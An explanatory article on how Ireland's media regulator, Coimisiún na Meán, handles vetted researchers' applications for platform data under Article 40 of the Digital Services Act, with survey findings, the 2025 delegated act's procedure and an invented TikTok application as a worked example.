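# Coimisiún na Meán and vetted researchers' access to platform data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

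## How Ireland's media regulator came to decide most applications (2022 to 2024)

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets researchers obtain data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study the risks these services pose to society. Researchers apply directly to the company for data that is already public. For non-public data, the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base must first approve the researcher and then require the company to provide the data. Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X all have their EU bases in Ireland, so most applications for non-public data go to the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (Irish for "Media Commission").

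Before the DSA, researchers had no right to access platform data. They depended on whatever platforms chose to offer, which limited what they could study, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a set of answers for applicants.

### What the largest platforms must do

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted the DSA in October 2022 as Regulation (EU) 2022/2065. It governs online intermediaries, which are companies that transmit or store other people's content, such as posts, videos and product listings. Under the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000, a platform could be liable for a user's illegal post if it received notice and left the post up. Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues explain in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (2025) that the DSA keeps this rule and adds duties about how a platform runs from day to day.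 For example, a platform that removes a post must tell the user why and offer a way to appeal, according to the European Commission's *The Digital Services Act*.

The heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, and that the European Commission (the EU's executive) has designated as very large under Article 33. Very large platforms (VLOPs) and search engines (VLOSEs) are separate categories in the law, but Article 40 applies to both in the same way. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company of the designation. If a service stays below the threshold for a full year, the Commission must end the designation, as it did for the pornography site Stripchat in May 2025.

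A very large platform has to look for systemic risks, which are risks to society that stem from its design, its functioning or the way people use it. It must do this at least once a year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 34 lists four groups of them:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, media pluralism, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection;
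- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The list is a minimum, and its terms are broad. Seiling and colleagues report that critics find the term "systemic risk" vague and object that the companies largely interpret it. They add that researchers and regulators will also shape its meaning, because every application for data has to name a systemic risk and argue that the data is relevant to it.

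Article 35 requires a company that finds a risk to reduce it with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. Its examples include changing the design of the service, moderating content faster, checking users' ages, and testing and adapting recommender systems. A recommender system is the software that selects and orders what each user sees, such as a video feed or a list of search results. These systems come first among the factors that a company must examine in its risk assessment. Very large platforms that use one must also offer users a version that does not rely on profiling them, such as a chronological feed.

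The company therefore assesses its own product, and it hires the outside auditors who check the work. Article 40 also allows researchers whom the company has not chosen to look at the data.

### Who decides under each route

Article 40 first covers regulators, who can demand data to check whether a company complies with the DSA and can require it to explain how its recommender systems work. It then creates two routes for researchers to get data.

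Article 40(12) covers public data, meaning data that anyone can see in the platform's interface, such as public posts. Researchers apply to the platform, which decides whether they meet four conditions. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to keep the data secure and protect personal data, and show that the data and the period they ask for are necessary and proportionate. They do not have to work at a university, since the paragraph includes people at non-profit organisations. The platform must give researchers who meet the conditions access without undue delay, and in real time where that is technically possible. No regulator takes part in the application, and Coimisiún na Meán tells researchers that it cannot make a public-data request on their behalf.

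Vetted access, under paragraphs 4 to 11, also covers data that is not public. Seiling and colleagues list personalised recommendation histories and internal documents among the things a researcher could request. Applicants must meet the same four conditions and three more: they must be affiliated with a research organisation, which can include a civil society group that does scientific research; their project must serve the purposes in the law; and they must commit to publishing the results free of charge. Those purposes are somewhat wider than the ones in the public-data paragraph, since they also include studying whether the measures a platform took under Article 35 work.

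Under vetted access, a regulator decides each application. If the applicants meet the conditions, the regulator grants them the status of vetted researcher for that one project and sends the platform a reasoned request, which is a formal demand for specified data by a specified date. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change. It can do so on only two grounds: it does not have the data, or access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. A platform that asks for a change must also propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator rules on the proposal within another 15 days.

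Researchers don't have to live in the EU to use either route, but the risk they study must arise there. Coimisiún na Meán noted in its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) that platforms have much more discretion over public data, because they set the requirements and the standard for approval. For vetted access, the regulator decides which data the platform must share and how. On its page *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, it still asks researchers to check first whether public data would be enough for their project.

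### Why the country of establishment decides

Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, the authority that applies the DSA there. The coordinator of establishment decides on applications for vetted access. This is the coordinator in the country where the platform has its main EU establishment or, if it has none, its legal representative. Roblox, an American games platform, appointed a representative in the Netherlands, so the Dutch coordinator decides on applications for its data.

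This follows the DSA's general division of labour. Under Article 56, the country where an online service has its main establishment is in principle solely responsible for supervising it, apart from the powers given to the European Commission. A company with users in all 27 member states therefore deals with one national authority. If each coordinator had approved its own country's researchers, a single platform might have faced 27 interpretations of the same seven conditions. The drawback is that a regulator's workload depends on where companies registered their European subsidiaries, which has little to do with where the researchers are or how large the regulator is.

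A researcher at a German university who wants data from TikTok may apply to the German coordinator instead of directly to Coimisiún na Meán. The German coordinator carries out an initial assessment and forwards the file to Dublin. Coimisiún na Meán must take due account of that assessment but makes the final decision. It encourages researchers in the EU to apply in their own country first, partly because it expects many applications and partly because a national authority is better placed to judge whether a local institute counts as a research organisation or is free of commercial ties.

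The European Commission's list of designated services gives a coordinator and a designation date for each service, so it can be used to work out how much falls to Ireland. The table counts each service under the coordinator named in the 6 November 2026 version of the list.

| Date | Designated services | Irish coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023, first designations | 19 | 13 |
| February 2024 | 22 | 13 |
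| September 2025 | 25 | 15 |
| November 2026 | 28 | 17 |

The September 2025 figures match those in Coimisiún na Meán's survey report from that month. The total of 25 then must still have included Stripchat, whose duties continued for four months after the Commission ended its designation. Two of the services added since then are Irish-based: WhatsApp, added in January 2026, and ChatGPT, added on 31 August 2026. Reddit and Roblox were added on the same day as ChatGPT and are the responsibility of the Netherlands, which now has six services. Czechia has two, and Cyprus, Germany and Luxembourg have one each. The three August additions have until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Without those three, Ireland is responsible for 16 of 25 services.

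The Irish share has thus stayed close to 60 per cent since early 2024. Ireland's share of the applications is probably higher, because researchers are much more interested in some services than in others. In spring 2025, Coimisiún na Meán asked 116 researchers which data they planned to request. They most often named TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, and the top seven services were all based in Ireland. Few researchers seem to want data from Zalando, the fashion retailer under German supervision.

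Seiling and colleagues call this a "bottleneck position" and see it as a risk to the whole scheme. If the Irish regulator is short of staff, or yields to pressure from companies that matter to the Irish economy, researchers in every country are affected, and they cannot take the same application to another country for a different decision. Seiling and colleagues propose proper funding for coordinators, guarantees of their independence and closer coordination between countries. The initial assessment helps with the workload but does not address the concern about independence, because the Irish regulator still makes the final decision.

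### Coimisiún na Meán and section 187

Ireland set up Coimisiún na Meán in March 2023, a month before the first designations. The regulator's *Information for students* gives that date and describes protecting children online as one of its key priorities. Coimisiún na Meán regulates television, radio and video-on-demand, supports the development of the Irish media, and supervises online platforms under the country's Online Safety Framework, the set of laws on how digital services protect people from harm. Researchers' applications go to a dedicated team in its research and strategy unit, which it staffed with academics.

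An EU regulation applies in every member state without being copied into national law, but Ireland still had to add the new task to its own statutes. It did so in the Digital Services Act 2024, an Irish law with the same name as the European one. Section 41 of the Irish act added section 187, "Designation of vetted researchers", to the Broadcasting Act 2009, with effect from 17 February 2024. The Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009*, an updated text of the statute, contains the wording. In section 187, "the Commission" means Coimisiún na Meán, whereas in the DSA it means the European Commission.

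Under Irish law, a researcher applies to the regulator in the form it prescribes and specifies the research in the application. If another country's coordinator has sent the regulator a file with its initial assessment, the law treats that file as the researcher's application, so the researcher does not have to apply again.

At any time before it decides, the regulator can send the applicant a written notice requiring more information, which the applicant must supply within the period stated in the notice. The regulator can ask about the applicant's credentials and about anything else it needs to draft the reasoned request, such as a more exact description of the data. This provision is sensible, because approving a researcher would achieve little if the regulator could not tell the platform what to hand over.

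The regulator then assesses whether the applicant meets the conditions. If so, it "may designate" that person as a vetted researcher for the research in the application; if not, it may refuse. It must notify the applicant in writing either way. Under Article 40(8) of the DSA, however, the coordinator "shall" grant the status to researchers who demonstrate that they meet all the conditions. EU law prevails where it conflicts with national law, so the Irish wording is very unlikely to let the regulator refuse a researcher who qualifies. Its discretion lies mainly in deciding whether the conditions are met, and some of them, especially necessity and proportionality, leave plenty of room for judgement.

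Under the last two subsections, the platform "shall provide access to data" to a vetted researcher once the regulator has issued a reasoned request for that person. The regulator must also give the researcher a copy of the request, so the researcher can check that the platform has provided all the data requested.

Section 187 sets no deadline for the decision. The DSA requires only that the coordinator decide "without undue delay", and it left the detailed procedure to a later act, which the European Commission adopted on 1 July 2025. Ireland therefore had the legal power to vet researchers for well over a year before the EU settled the procedure.

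### What Dublin decides and what Brussels enforces

If a platform ignores a data access request, the Irish regulator cannot punish it under the DSA. Only the European Commission can open proceedings and impose a fine, because Article 56 gives it exclusive power to enforce Section 5 of Chapter III, which sets out the special duties of very large platforms and includes Article 40. For the DSA's more general duties, such as giving users reasons for removing their posts, the Commission and the national authority both have powers over these companies.

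Coimisiún na Meán assesses the researchers, drafts and sends the reasoned request, and rules on any amendment the platform asks for. It also tells the European Board for Digital Services, where the national coordinators meet, which researchers it has approved and for what purpose. If it later investigates and finds that a researcher no longer meets the conditions, it must end the access after hearing the researcher.

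The Commission confirmed this division in May 2026, after a meeting with coordinators and platforms. In *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), it wrote that the coordinators assess individual applications while "ultimate responsibility" for enforcing vetted access remains with the Commission. It had already fined X in a case that included researchers' access to public data. If a platform does not respond to an approved request, the researcher therefore depends first on Coimisiún na Meán, which can insist that the request stands, and then on the Commission, which alone can impose a financial penalty for refusal.

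## What researchers could not see from outside, and what they planned to ask for (2023 to 2025)

While the EU and Ireland were setting up vetted access, researchers lost two of their main sources of social media data. Around 2010, many platforms began offering an application programming interface (API), through which a researcher's software can request posts directly from the platform. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), a history of data access, calls the years that followed a "golden age". But the companies offered these interfaces voluntarily and could withdraw them at any time.

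Twitter, now X, announced in February 2023 that it would end free access to its data, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. Academics could previously collect about 10 million tweets a month, according to The Japan Times (2023), though Nieman Lab, a Harvard site on journalism, puts the old limit at 100 million. The new $100 plan allowed 10,000. The plans a researcher would need for any substantial study cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month, according to Nieman Lab. In a survey described in CJR's *What happened to academic research on Twitter* (2023), researchers reported more than 100 projects that they had cancelled, halted or moved to other platforms.

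Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for searching public posts on Facebook and Instagram, on 14 August 2024. Meta's *CrowdTangle* (2024) directs researchers to a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which the company says it designed to meet new legal requirements and its own privacy standards. A letter on the website of CDT (2024), an American digital rights group, argued that the library was much weaker. CrowdTangle users could download any public data in the system, whereas the library covered a limited set of Facebook data and selected Instagram accounts. Researchers also had to refresh every library query after 30 days, which made it hard to follow a subject over a long period.

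Research APIs also leave out some of what users see. Meta's rules exclude accounts with too few followers, and TikTok's exclude creators under 18. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) estimates that the age rule would remove 0.64 per cent of the posts in its sample, all by five creators. Most studies would lose little, but the rule seriously limits research on young people's own videos.

### Scraping, donated data and test accounts

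Researchers can still collect public posts by scraping, using a program to read web pages and save their contents. They don't need the platform's cooperation, but they take a legal risk. Seiling and colleagues describe independent researchers before the DSA as working in a legal grey zone, where companies might retaliate. Scraping also collects only the posts, while researchers studying a recommender system need to know who was shown them.

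Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can ask a platform for a copy of their own data and donate it to a study. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes this process as fragmented and mostly retrospective. Donated data records real behaviour, but researchers cannot use it to change one factor while holding the others constant. To do that, they create test accounts, often called sock puppets, and program them to behave in a chosen way.

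In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) used this method to study TikTok's "For You" feed. Each week for 27 weeks, they set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. The team attempted 567 runs and could use 323. They lost runs when TikTok flagged an account as a bot or a phone disconnected, as they recount in *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*.

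The usable runs produced 284,093 recommendations. About a quarter had an English transcript, from which three language models classified the video's politics by majority vote. Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts saw attacks on their own party 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.8 per cent for Republican accounts.

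The study is good evidence that the two groups of new accounts got different feeds, but it doesn't show why. The team built 48 models of what TikTok would recommend if it relied only on visible measures of popularity, such as likes, comments and follower counts. None produced a gap as large as the real one. But TikTok also has engagement data that outsiders can't see, so a kind of popularity the team couldn't measure could still be the cause. The training videos also differed. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. And every account was a week old at most, so the results are weak evidence about the feeds of people who have used TikTok for years.

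Repeating such an audit is difficult. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, spent about nine person-months trying to reproduce earlier audits. Those audits had found that following a creator changed the feed most, but in early 2025 the time an account spent watching a video appeared to matter more. The team then asked TikTok for the accounts' data under the GDPR. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most accounts had no record of their likes and follows, apparently because TikTok did not register those actions on its website. The recommender system may never have received the signals the team was trying to test. TikTok also banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 afterwards, and in Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the team had to give up there.

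Studies of real users avoid some of these problems. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X to keep a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold Republican policy priorities than those who kept it, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, perhaps because users kept following the accounts they had discovered through it.

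This is much stronger evidence about effects on people than test accounts can provide. But the experiment was possible only because X let users choose between two feeds. The researchers mostly relied on participants' own reports that they had kept to their assigned feed, and X could have changed its algorithm during the study without the researchers' knowledge. They could compare the algorithmic feed as a whole with a chronological one, but could not compare different ranking formulas.

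### What the platform's own records would add

A recommender system typically gathers candidate posts for each user, predicts how likely the user is to watch, like or comment on each one, and orders the posts by a score that combines these predictions. A ranking log records these steps. With logs from the 2024 campaign, a researcher could check whether anti-Democratic videos ranked highly on TikTok because the system predicted that people would watch them for longer, or because of some other rule. The logs would not show what the same users would have seen under a different formula.

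For that, a researcher needs the results of an A/B test, in which a company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a feature and compares what they do. These results also show what the company knew when it chose a version. For example, if a new feed increased both viewing time and complaints about harmful posts, the company should have the figures. But its tests cover only the versions it tried and the outcomes it measured.

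When a post disappears, outsiders often can't tell whether the author deleted it or the platform removed it, and they may see no sign at all if the platform shows a post to fewer people. Moderation records can show what the platform did, when and under which rule. Researchers need these records to judge whether a measure against illegal content works, because they can't tell from the posts still online how quickly the platform removed the others.

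Suppose a video about an election gets 10,000 views on Monday and 100,000 on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning, a celebrity shares the video and the platform begins testing a new ranking formula. A researcher outside the platform sees only that daily views rose by 90,000.

The platform's logs show that 58,000 of Tuesday's views came from the recommended feed and 42,000 from shared links. The new formula can't be credited with all 58,000, because the celebrity's followers liked the video and commented on it, which would have raised its score under the old formula too. Some people who found the video in their feed also sent the link to friends, so ranking led to some of the link views.

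The test can separate the two causes, because the platform randomly divided its 2 million users into equal groups:

| Invented figures | Old formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Monday's views, before the test | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Tuesday's views from the feed | 20,000 | 38,000 |
| Tuesday's views from shared links | 20,000 | 22,000 |
| Tuesday's views in total | 40,000 | 60,000 |

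The celebrity's post was equally likely to reach either group, so the difference of 20,000 views measures the effect of the new formula. If everyone had kept the old formula, the video would have had about 80,000 views on Tuesday, so the new one accounts for about 20,000 of the 90,000 extra views and the sharing for the other 70,000. The estimate for the formula is probably a little low, since some people in the old group received links from friends in the new one. A platform can reduce this error by putting whole clusters of connected users in the same group.

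Outside researchers cannot run this test. They can use a browser extension to reorder the posts a volunteer sees, as Gauthier and colleagues report another team did on X, but this does not change what the platform shows everyone else.

### Which recommender data researchers can request

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 1 July 2025, known as the delegated act, sets the procedure for vetted access. Recital 13, an explanatory paragraph in its preamble, gives examples of data that researchers can request. Several of them concern recommender systems:

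- data about content recommendations, including the data that a platform uses to personalise them;
- records of what individual users saw and how they engaged with it;
- results of A/B tests and other tests of new features before launch;
- data on moderation systems, including logs of changes to them and archives of moderated posts.

The recital doesn't use the term "ranking log", but its first example is broad enough to include one. The recital also mentions users' networks, advertising prices and the targeting of advertisements, and notes that the range of useful data may change. A platform can still object that the requested data does not exist. In the invented example, a researcher could ask for the results of Tuesday's test but probably could not make the platform run a new one.

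Seiling and colleagues point out that researchers also have to specify the data they want without knowing what the company collects. The delegated act therefore requires each very large platform to publish a catalogue of the available data and its structure. The company writes its own catalogue, which need not be complete, but researchers may also request data that is not in it.

### What 116 researchers planned to request

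Coimisiún na Meán ran its survey from March to May 2025, before the European Commission had adopted the final procedure. It sent the survey to research networks and individual contacts and asked them to pass it on, a method called snowball sampling. The 116 respondents are therefore not a representative sample. Of these, 28 per cent were from Ireland, which has about 1 per cent of the EU's population, and people who already wanted platform data had more reason to reply. The regulator calls the figures on demand "indicative rather than definitive".

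Of the respondents, 103 (89 per cent) expected to apply for vetted access. Together they planned 602 applications in the first year, or almost six each, partly because each application covers only one service, so a study that compares five platforms needs five applications. They expected to submit 448 within the first six months, of which 317 (71 per cent) were for services based in Ireland, although Ireland had only 60 per cent of the designated services at the time. The total is a poor forecast, since planning an application doesn't commit anyone to submitting it and only 16 per cent of respondents had full funding for theirs.

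Their experience with the platforms' own access programmes helps to explain the interest. Of the 27 respondents who had used one, 2 received all the data they requested, 16 received part of it and 9 received nothing. The group is too small for a reliable success rate, but partial access seems to have been common.

Respondents could choose several types of data. The most popular was anonymous data about individuals, such as histories of what they engaged with (57 per cent), followed by data on platform systems or governance (55 per cent), which includes much of what a study of a recommender system would need. Pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each person's name, was chosen by 53 per cent, and 34 per cent wanted data that directly identifies people. The regulator warned that the GDPR still applies to pseudonymised data. Yet far more respondents expected to use an API (67 per cent)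 or have the data sent securely to their own organisation (61 per cent) than to work in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system in which researchers can analyse data but not take it away. Only a third expected to use one run by the platform, and a third expected to use one run by another organisation.

Forty-two per cent of respondents said the main risk they planned to study was harm to civic discourse, elections and public security, and 19 per cent said harm to fundamental rights. Fewer named public health and the protection of minors (8 per cent), illegal content (7 per cent), gender-based violence (6 per cent) or physical or mental well-being (3 per cent). If actual applications followed this pattern, vetted access would produce little evidence on child protection, one of the Irish regulator's priorities.

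Respondents most often named funding as an obstacle (58 per cent), followed by the application process (47 per cent) and the compliance requirements (45 per cent). A third said their organisations lacked the necessary infrastructure or legal support. Forty-three per cent worried about legal, personal or safety consequences from studying a very large platform, and 23 per cent worried about such consequences because of their topic.

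## The 2025 delegated act and how an application is decided

The European Commission adopted the delegated act on 1 July 2025, more than two and a half years after the DSA. It had consulted the public twice, receiving 133 contributions to a call for evidence in 2023 and 109 on a draft in October 2024. The final text, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 9 October 2025 and took effect on 29 October.

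Article 40 already set the conditions researchers must meet and gave platforms the right to ask for a change. The delegated act adds a deadline for the decision and a mediation procedure, and specifies what evidence applicants must supply and what a reasoned request must contain.

The Irish regulator has also published an FAQ, which does not bind even the regulator itself, and a longer guidance document. The longer document is titled "Article 40 (4-11) DSA: Guidance for Applicants", according to Irish Legal News' *New guidance for researchers accessing big tech data*. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reports that the document covers the criteria, the application process and the regulator's expectations on data protection, security and proportionality. The regulator published it in February 2026, almost four months after the delegated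 act took effect, so the earliest applicants had to prepare without it.

An invented study of TikTok's recommender system can show how the procedure works. Three researchers at a Portuguese university want to know whether the "For You" feed shows 16- and 17-year-olds more dieting videos after they have watched one to the end. They also want to know whether a measure that TikTok took to break up runs of similar videos is effective. They plan to request:

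- three months of viewing histories from 20,000 randomly chosen accounts in Portugal, Spain and Italy, with a code in place of each user's name and the score that the recommender system gave each video;
- the results of TikTok's A/B tests of the measure;
- a log of changes to the recommender system over the same three months.

### Filing the application

The researchers register on the DSA data access portal, a website run by the European Commission, and one of them applies on behalf of the group. One application covers both vetted researcher status and the reasoned request. The portal handles the paperwork but not the data. TikTok does not accept direct applications for this data.

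The team can file with the Portuguese coordinator or directly with the Irish regulator, which prefers applications that come with a Portuguese assessment. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, an article by a law firm that advises platforms, describes this initial assessment as a preliminary view, which can cover whether the application is incomplete. The choice of route should not affect the outcome, since the coordinators have been working together to harmonise their assessments, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *European Commission adopts Delegated Act on Data Access*.

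Applying through the Portuguese coordinator may, however, leave the Irish regulator less time to decide. The 80 working days for a decision run from the submission of the application, and the delegated act defines an application as one submitted to either coordinator. The act sets no separate deadline for the initial assessment, so on that wording the time the file spends in Portugal counts towards the 80 days.

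Coimisiún na Meán assesses applications and supporting documents only in English or Irish, so the researchers have to translate their Portuguese employment contracts. If they also want data from Instagram, they need a second application, though they can reuse much of the text. Each application should list everyone who will work with the data, because neither the law nor the portal provides a way to add a colleague later without a new application.

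Under Ireland's *Digital Services Act 2024* (Law Reform Commission, 2024), an applicant who knowingly or recklessly gives the regulator false or misleading information commits an offence. The Act also allows the regulator to set an application fee.

### The seven conditions and the evidence for them

The table matches the conditions in Article 40(8) of the DSA with the evidence described in the delegated act.

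| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | An employment contract or other proof of a legal link, for each researcher |
| Independence from commercial interests | A declaration by each researcher about interests relevant to the project |
| Disclosure of funding | The funder, amount, type and duration of each contribution, and whether it is already awarded or still under evaluation |
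| Data security, confidentiality and protection of personal data | The risks, the measures against them and supporting documents, such as a commitment letter from the university |
| Necessity and proportionality of the data and time frames | The format and scope of the data, and the reasons for needing it |
| Research on systemic risks and measures against them | A description of the planned research |
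| Free publication of the results | A commitment by each researcher |

The delegated act lists a declaration as an example of acceptable evidence of independence, but Coimisiún na Meán seems to expect more. It tells applicants that they must demonstrate their independence and that disclosing a commercial interest is not enough. It refused a Dutch application in February 2026 partly because the applicants had not elaborated enough on their independence, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). The Portuguese team would be wise to explain any past work for TikTok instead of only signing a declaration. The FAQ includes a question about whether earlier funding from a platform is a problem, but the answer only restates the general condition.

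The team can name the protection of minors and people's physical and mental well-being, both in Article 34, as the purpose of the research. Studying TikTok's measure against repetitive videos also covers Article 35. Covering both articles is safer than studying the risk alone, because the FAQ joins the two purposes with "and", although Recital 13 of the delegated act refers to systemic risks "or their mitigation". The *Example DSA Model Application TikTok*, a teaching example, also covers both articles. It links health misinformation to two of the Article 34 risks and proposes testing TikTok's STEM feed, which shows science content, as a measure against that misinformation.

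Necessity and proportionality leave more room for disagreement. The researchers have to explain why they need 20,000 accounts when 2,000 might be enough, why they need three months, and why averages for each country would not answer the question. If they could get the data elsewhere, they must justify requesting it through this application, for example by showing that the other source is unreliable or that its format is unsuitable. Their case for the viewing histories is fairly strong, since public posts do not show who saw them. It would be weaker if they also asked for users' comments, many of which are public.

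The viewing histories are personal data even without names, so the application needs a legal basis under the GDPR. Under the delegated act, this can be either a task in the public interest or legitimate interests. The dieting videos a teenager watches might also reveal something about their health, which the GDPR treats as a special category of data. To use such data, the team needs a further ground, either substantial public interest or scientific research. It must also show that it has assessed the risks to the people in the data, for example through a formal study called a data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires one where the risk is likely to be high, and the Irish regulator recommends one in doubtful cases too. The regulator also advises applicants to consult their university's data protection officer before applying.

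The commitment to publish the results for free does not allow the team to publish the data. Vetted researchers may not share the data with researchers outside the application, or even with a journal's reviewers. A reviewer who doubts the dieting result cannot rerun the analysis, and another team that wants to repeat it has to apply for access itself.

### The decision and the reasoned request

The Irish regulator has 80 working days (16 weeks, not counting public holidays) to either send TikTok a reasoned request or tell the researchers why it cannot. It can take longer in "duly justified cases" if it gives the researchers its reasons and a new date. Recital 10 mentions transfers of data outside the EU and possible risks to the EU's security as reasons. The delegated act does not limit the length of an extension, and does not pause the deadline while the regulator waits for applicants to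 answer its questions.

The regulator may consult outside experts before it drafts the request, and again before it rules on an objection from the platform. The experts must sign a declaration that they have no financial or personal ties to either side. The regulator can also consult data protection authorities.

A reasoned request contains the date by which TikTok must provide access, the date on which access ends, the access modality, and a summary of the research topic and the data. It includes the researchers' names only where TikTok needs them to give access. The regulator publishes the summary and the modality on the portal, so later applicants can see what it has approved. It does not publish refusals there, although applicants would probably learn more from them about what to avoid.

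The access modality depends on how sensitive the data is. The regulator decides case by case, considering factors such as encryption, how long the researchers will store the data, their data protection training and any confidentiality agreement they propose. For the Portuguese study, the regulator could allow TikTok to send the A/B test results as files but keep the teenagers' viewing histories in a secure processing environment. TikTok suggests two modalities for vetted researchers, its own Virtual Compute Environment and the file-sharing service Dropbox, but these suggestions do not bind the regulator.

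If the regulator chooses a secure environment, it must obtain documents showing that the operator gives each researcher an individual login, keeps logs of who accesses the data and provides enough computing power for the project. These rules protect the people whose data is being studied. But if TikTok operates the environment, it also holds the access logs of the researchers who are investigating it. The delegated act allows another organisation to run the environment, which would avoid this.

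### If the platform objects

TikTok has 15 days from receiving the request to ask for an amendment. It might, for example, object that it deletes recommendation scores after 30 days and no longer has those for the three months in question. The regulator would then have to check whether TikTok has substantiated the objection and whether the lack of access is permanent or temporary. Recital 21 gives encryption and the non-existence of the data as possible justifications.

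Suppose TikTok also objects that the change log would reveal trade secrets. The regulator then weighs how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the access modality already prevents it. Under the same recital, commercial considerations are not automatically a ground for refusing access, but they can justify stricter security or confidentiality conditions. The regulator might therefore move the change log into the secure environment and leave the rest of the request unchanged.

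If TikTok disagrees with the ruling, it can ask for mediation, which the regulator may decline. If the regulator accepts, TikTok pays all the costs, and the regulator may invite the researchers to take part. The regulator must consider any agreement the parties reach and change the request where appropriate. If they fail to agree, the regulator's ruling stands.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides on the application | 80 working days, extendable |
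| TikTok asks for an amendment | 15 days |
| Regulator rules on it | 15 days |
| TikTok asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

If each side uses all the time it is allowed, the process takes about 33 weeks, even without an extension or a court case. The delegated act does not settle whether TikTok must provide the data while mediation continues.

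### Challenging a decision in Ireland

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act expressly gives platforms a right to appeal a reasoned request, as the Irish regulator's FAQ notes. Irish law, which the FAQ leaves out, lets a platform ask the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether the regulator acted lawfully. Under the delegated act, mediation does not affect the parties' right to go to court. Matheson expects that a platform would have to go to court if it believes the researcher is not entitled to any data at all, since neither ground for amending a request covers that objection.

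Under the Law Reform Commission's text of the Broadcasting Act, anyone seeking judicial review must ask the High Court for permission within 28 days of the decision, unless there is a good reason for the delay and the circumstances were outside their control. A further appeal is normally possible only on a point of law of exceptional public importance.

The 28-day deadline for challenging the original request can pass before the amendment procedure ends. TikTok, for example, could take 15 days to ask for an amendment, and the regulator could take another 15 to rule on it. A cautious platform might therefore go to court while its amendment request is still pending. The regulator could then ask the High Court to pause the case until the regulator has ruled on the amendment request.

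Researchers can also request a review within 14 days of a refusal under section 189, as set out by the Law Reform Commission, and the regulator must appoint an independent person to conduct it. The reviewer can recommend that the regulator uphold its decision or set it aside and reconsider, but the recommendation is not binding. The reviewer has no fixed deadline, so a researcher who waits for the result may miss the 28-day deadline for going to court. The FAQ's answer on rejected applications mentions only the simpler option of submitting a new application, which could mean another wait of 80 working days.

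### Using the data and losing access

TikTok must notify the regulator within three working days of giving the Portuguese team access. It must also supply any documentation the researchers need to understand the data, such as a codebook that explains each variable. It cannot add its own rules on storing, refreshing or deleting data, or restrict standard analysis software in a way that may hinder the research, unless the reasoned request contains those conditions. Under vetted access, a platform could not by itself impose a condition like Meta's rule that researchers refresh each query in its Content Library after 30 days.

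The researchers may use the data only for the project in their application. If they need more time, they have to apply again, ideally at least four months before their access ends.

Irish law lets the regulator withdraw access only after it has investigated and found that a researcher no longer meets the conditions, perhaps because they have left the university for a commercial job. This is more restrictive than Matheson's advice to its clients that the regulator may withdraw access at any time. The regulator's investigator can copy records and request information from people at the researcher's workplace. The regulator must then give written notice with its reasons, consider the researcher's response and allow 14 days before access ends. The researcher can also ask for an independent review.

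### Data catalogues and what counts as data

The Portuguese team can't know which scores TikTok stores or for how long. The data catalogue that each platform must publish should help. It should cover data on the risks the platform has identified in its own assessments and on its measures against them. The platform must also suggest access modalities for the data in the catalogue. TikTok groups its example datasets under headings such as illegal content and civic discourse. To save work, a platform may reuse documents it wrote for advertisers or app developers.

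Under Recital 8, researchers can request data that is not in the catalogue. Otherwise, a platform could put data beyond their reach by leaving it out. A catalogue built from a company's risk assessment also has gaps wherever the company has overlooked a risk, and outside researchers might find some of those risks.

Annabell's more basic objection, in *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026), is that the law never defines "data". A floating signifier, a concept from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, is a word whose meaning is open enough for rival groups to define it differently. Annabell argues that platforms exploit this openness to narrow "data" to ready-made, numerical, aggregated and anonymous datasets. This would suit researchers who analyse large tables and disadvantage those who want to read documents or study a few cases closely.

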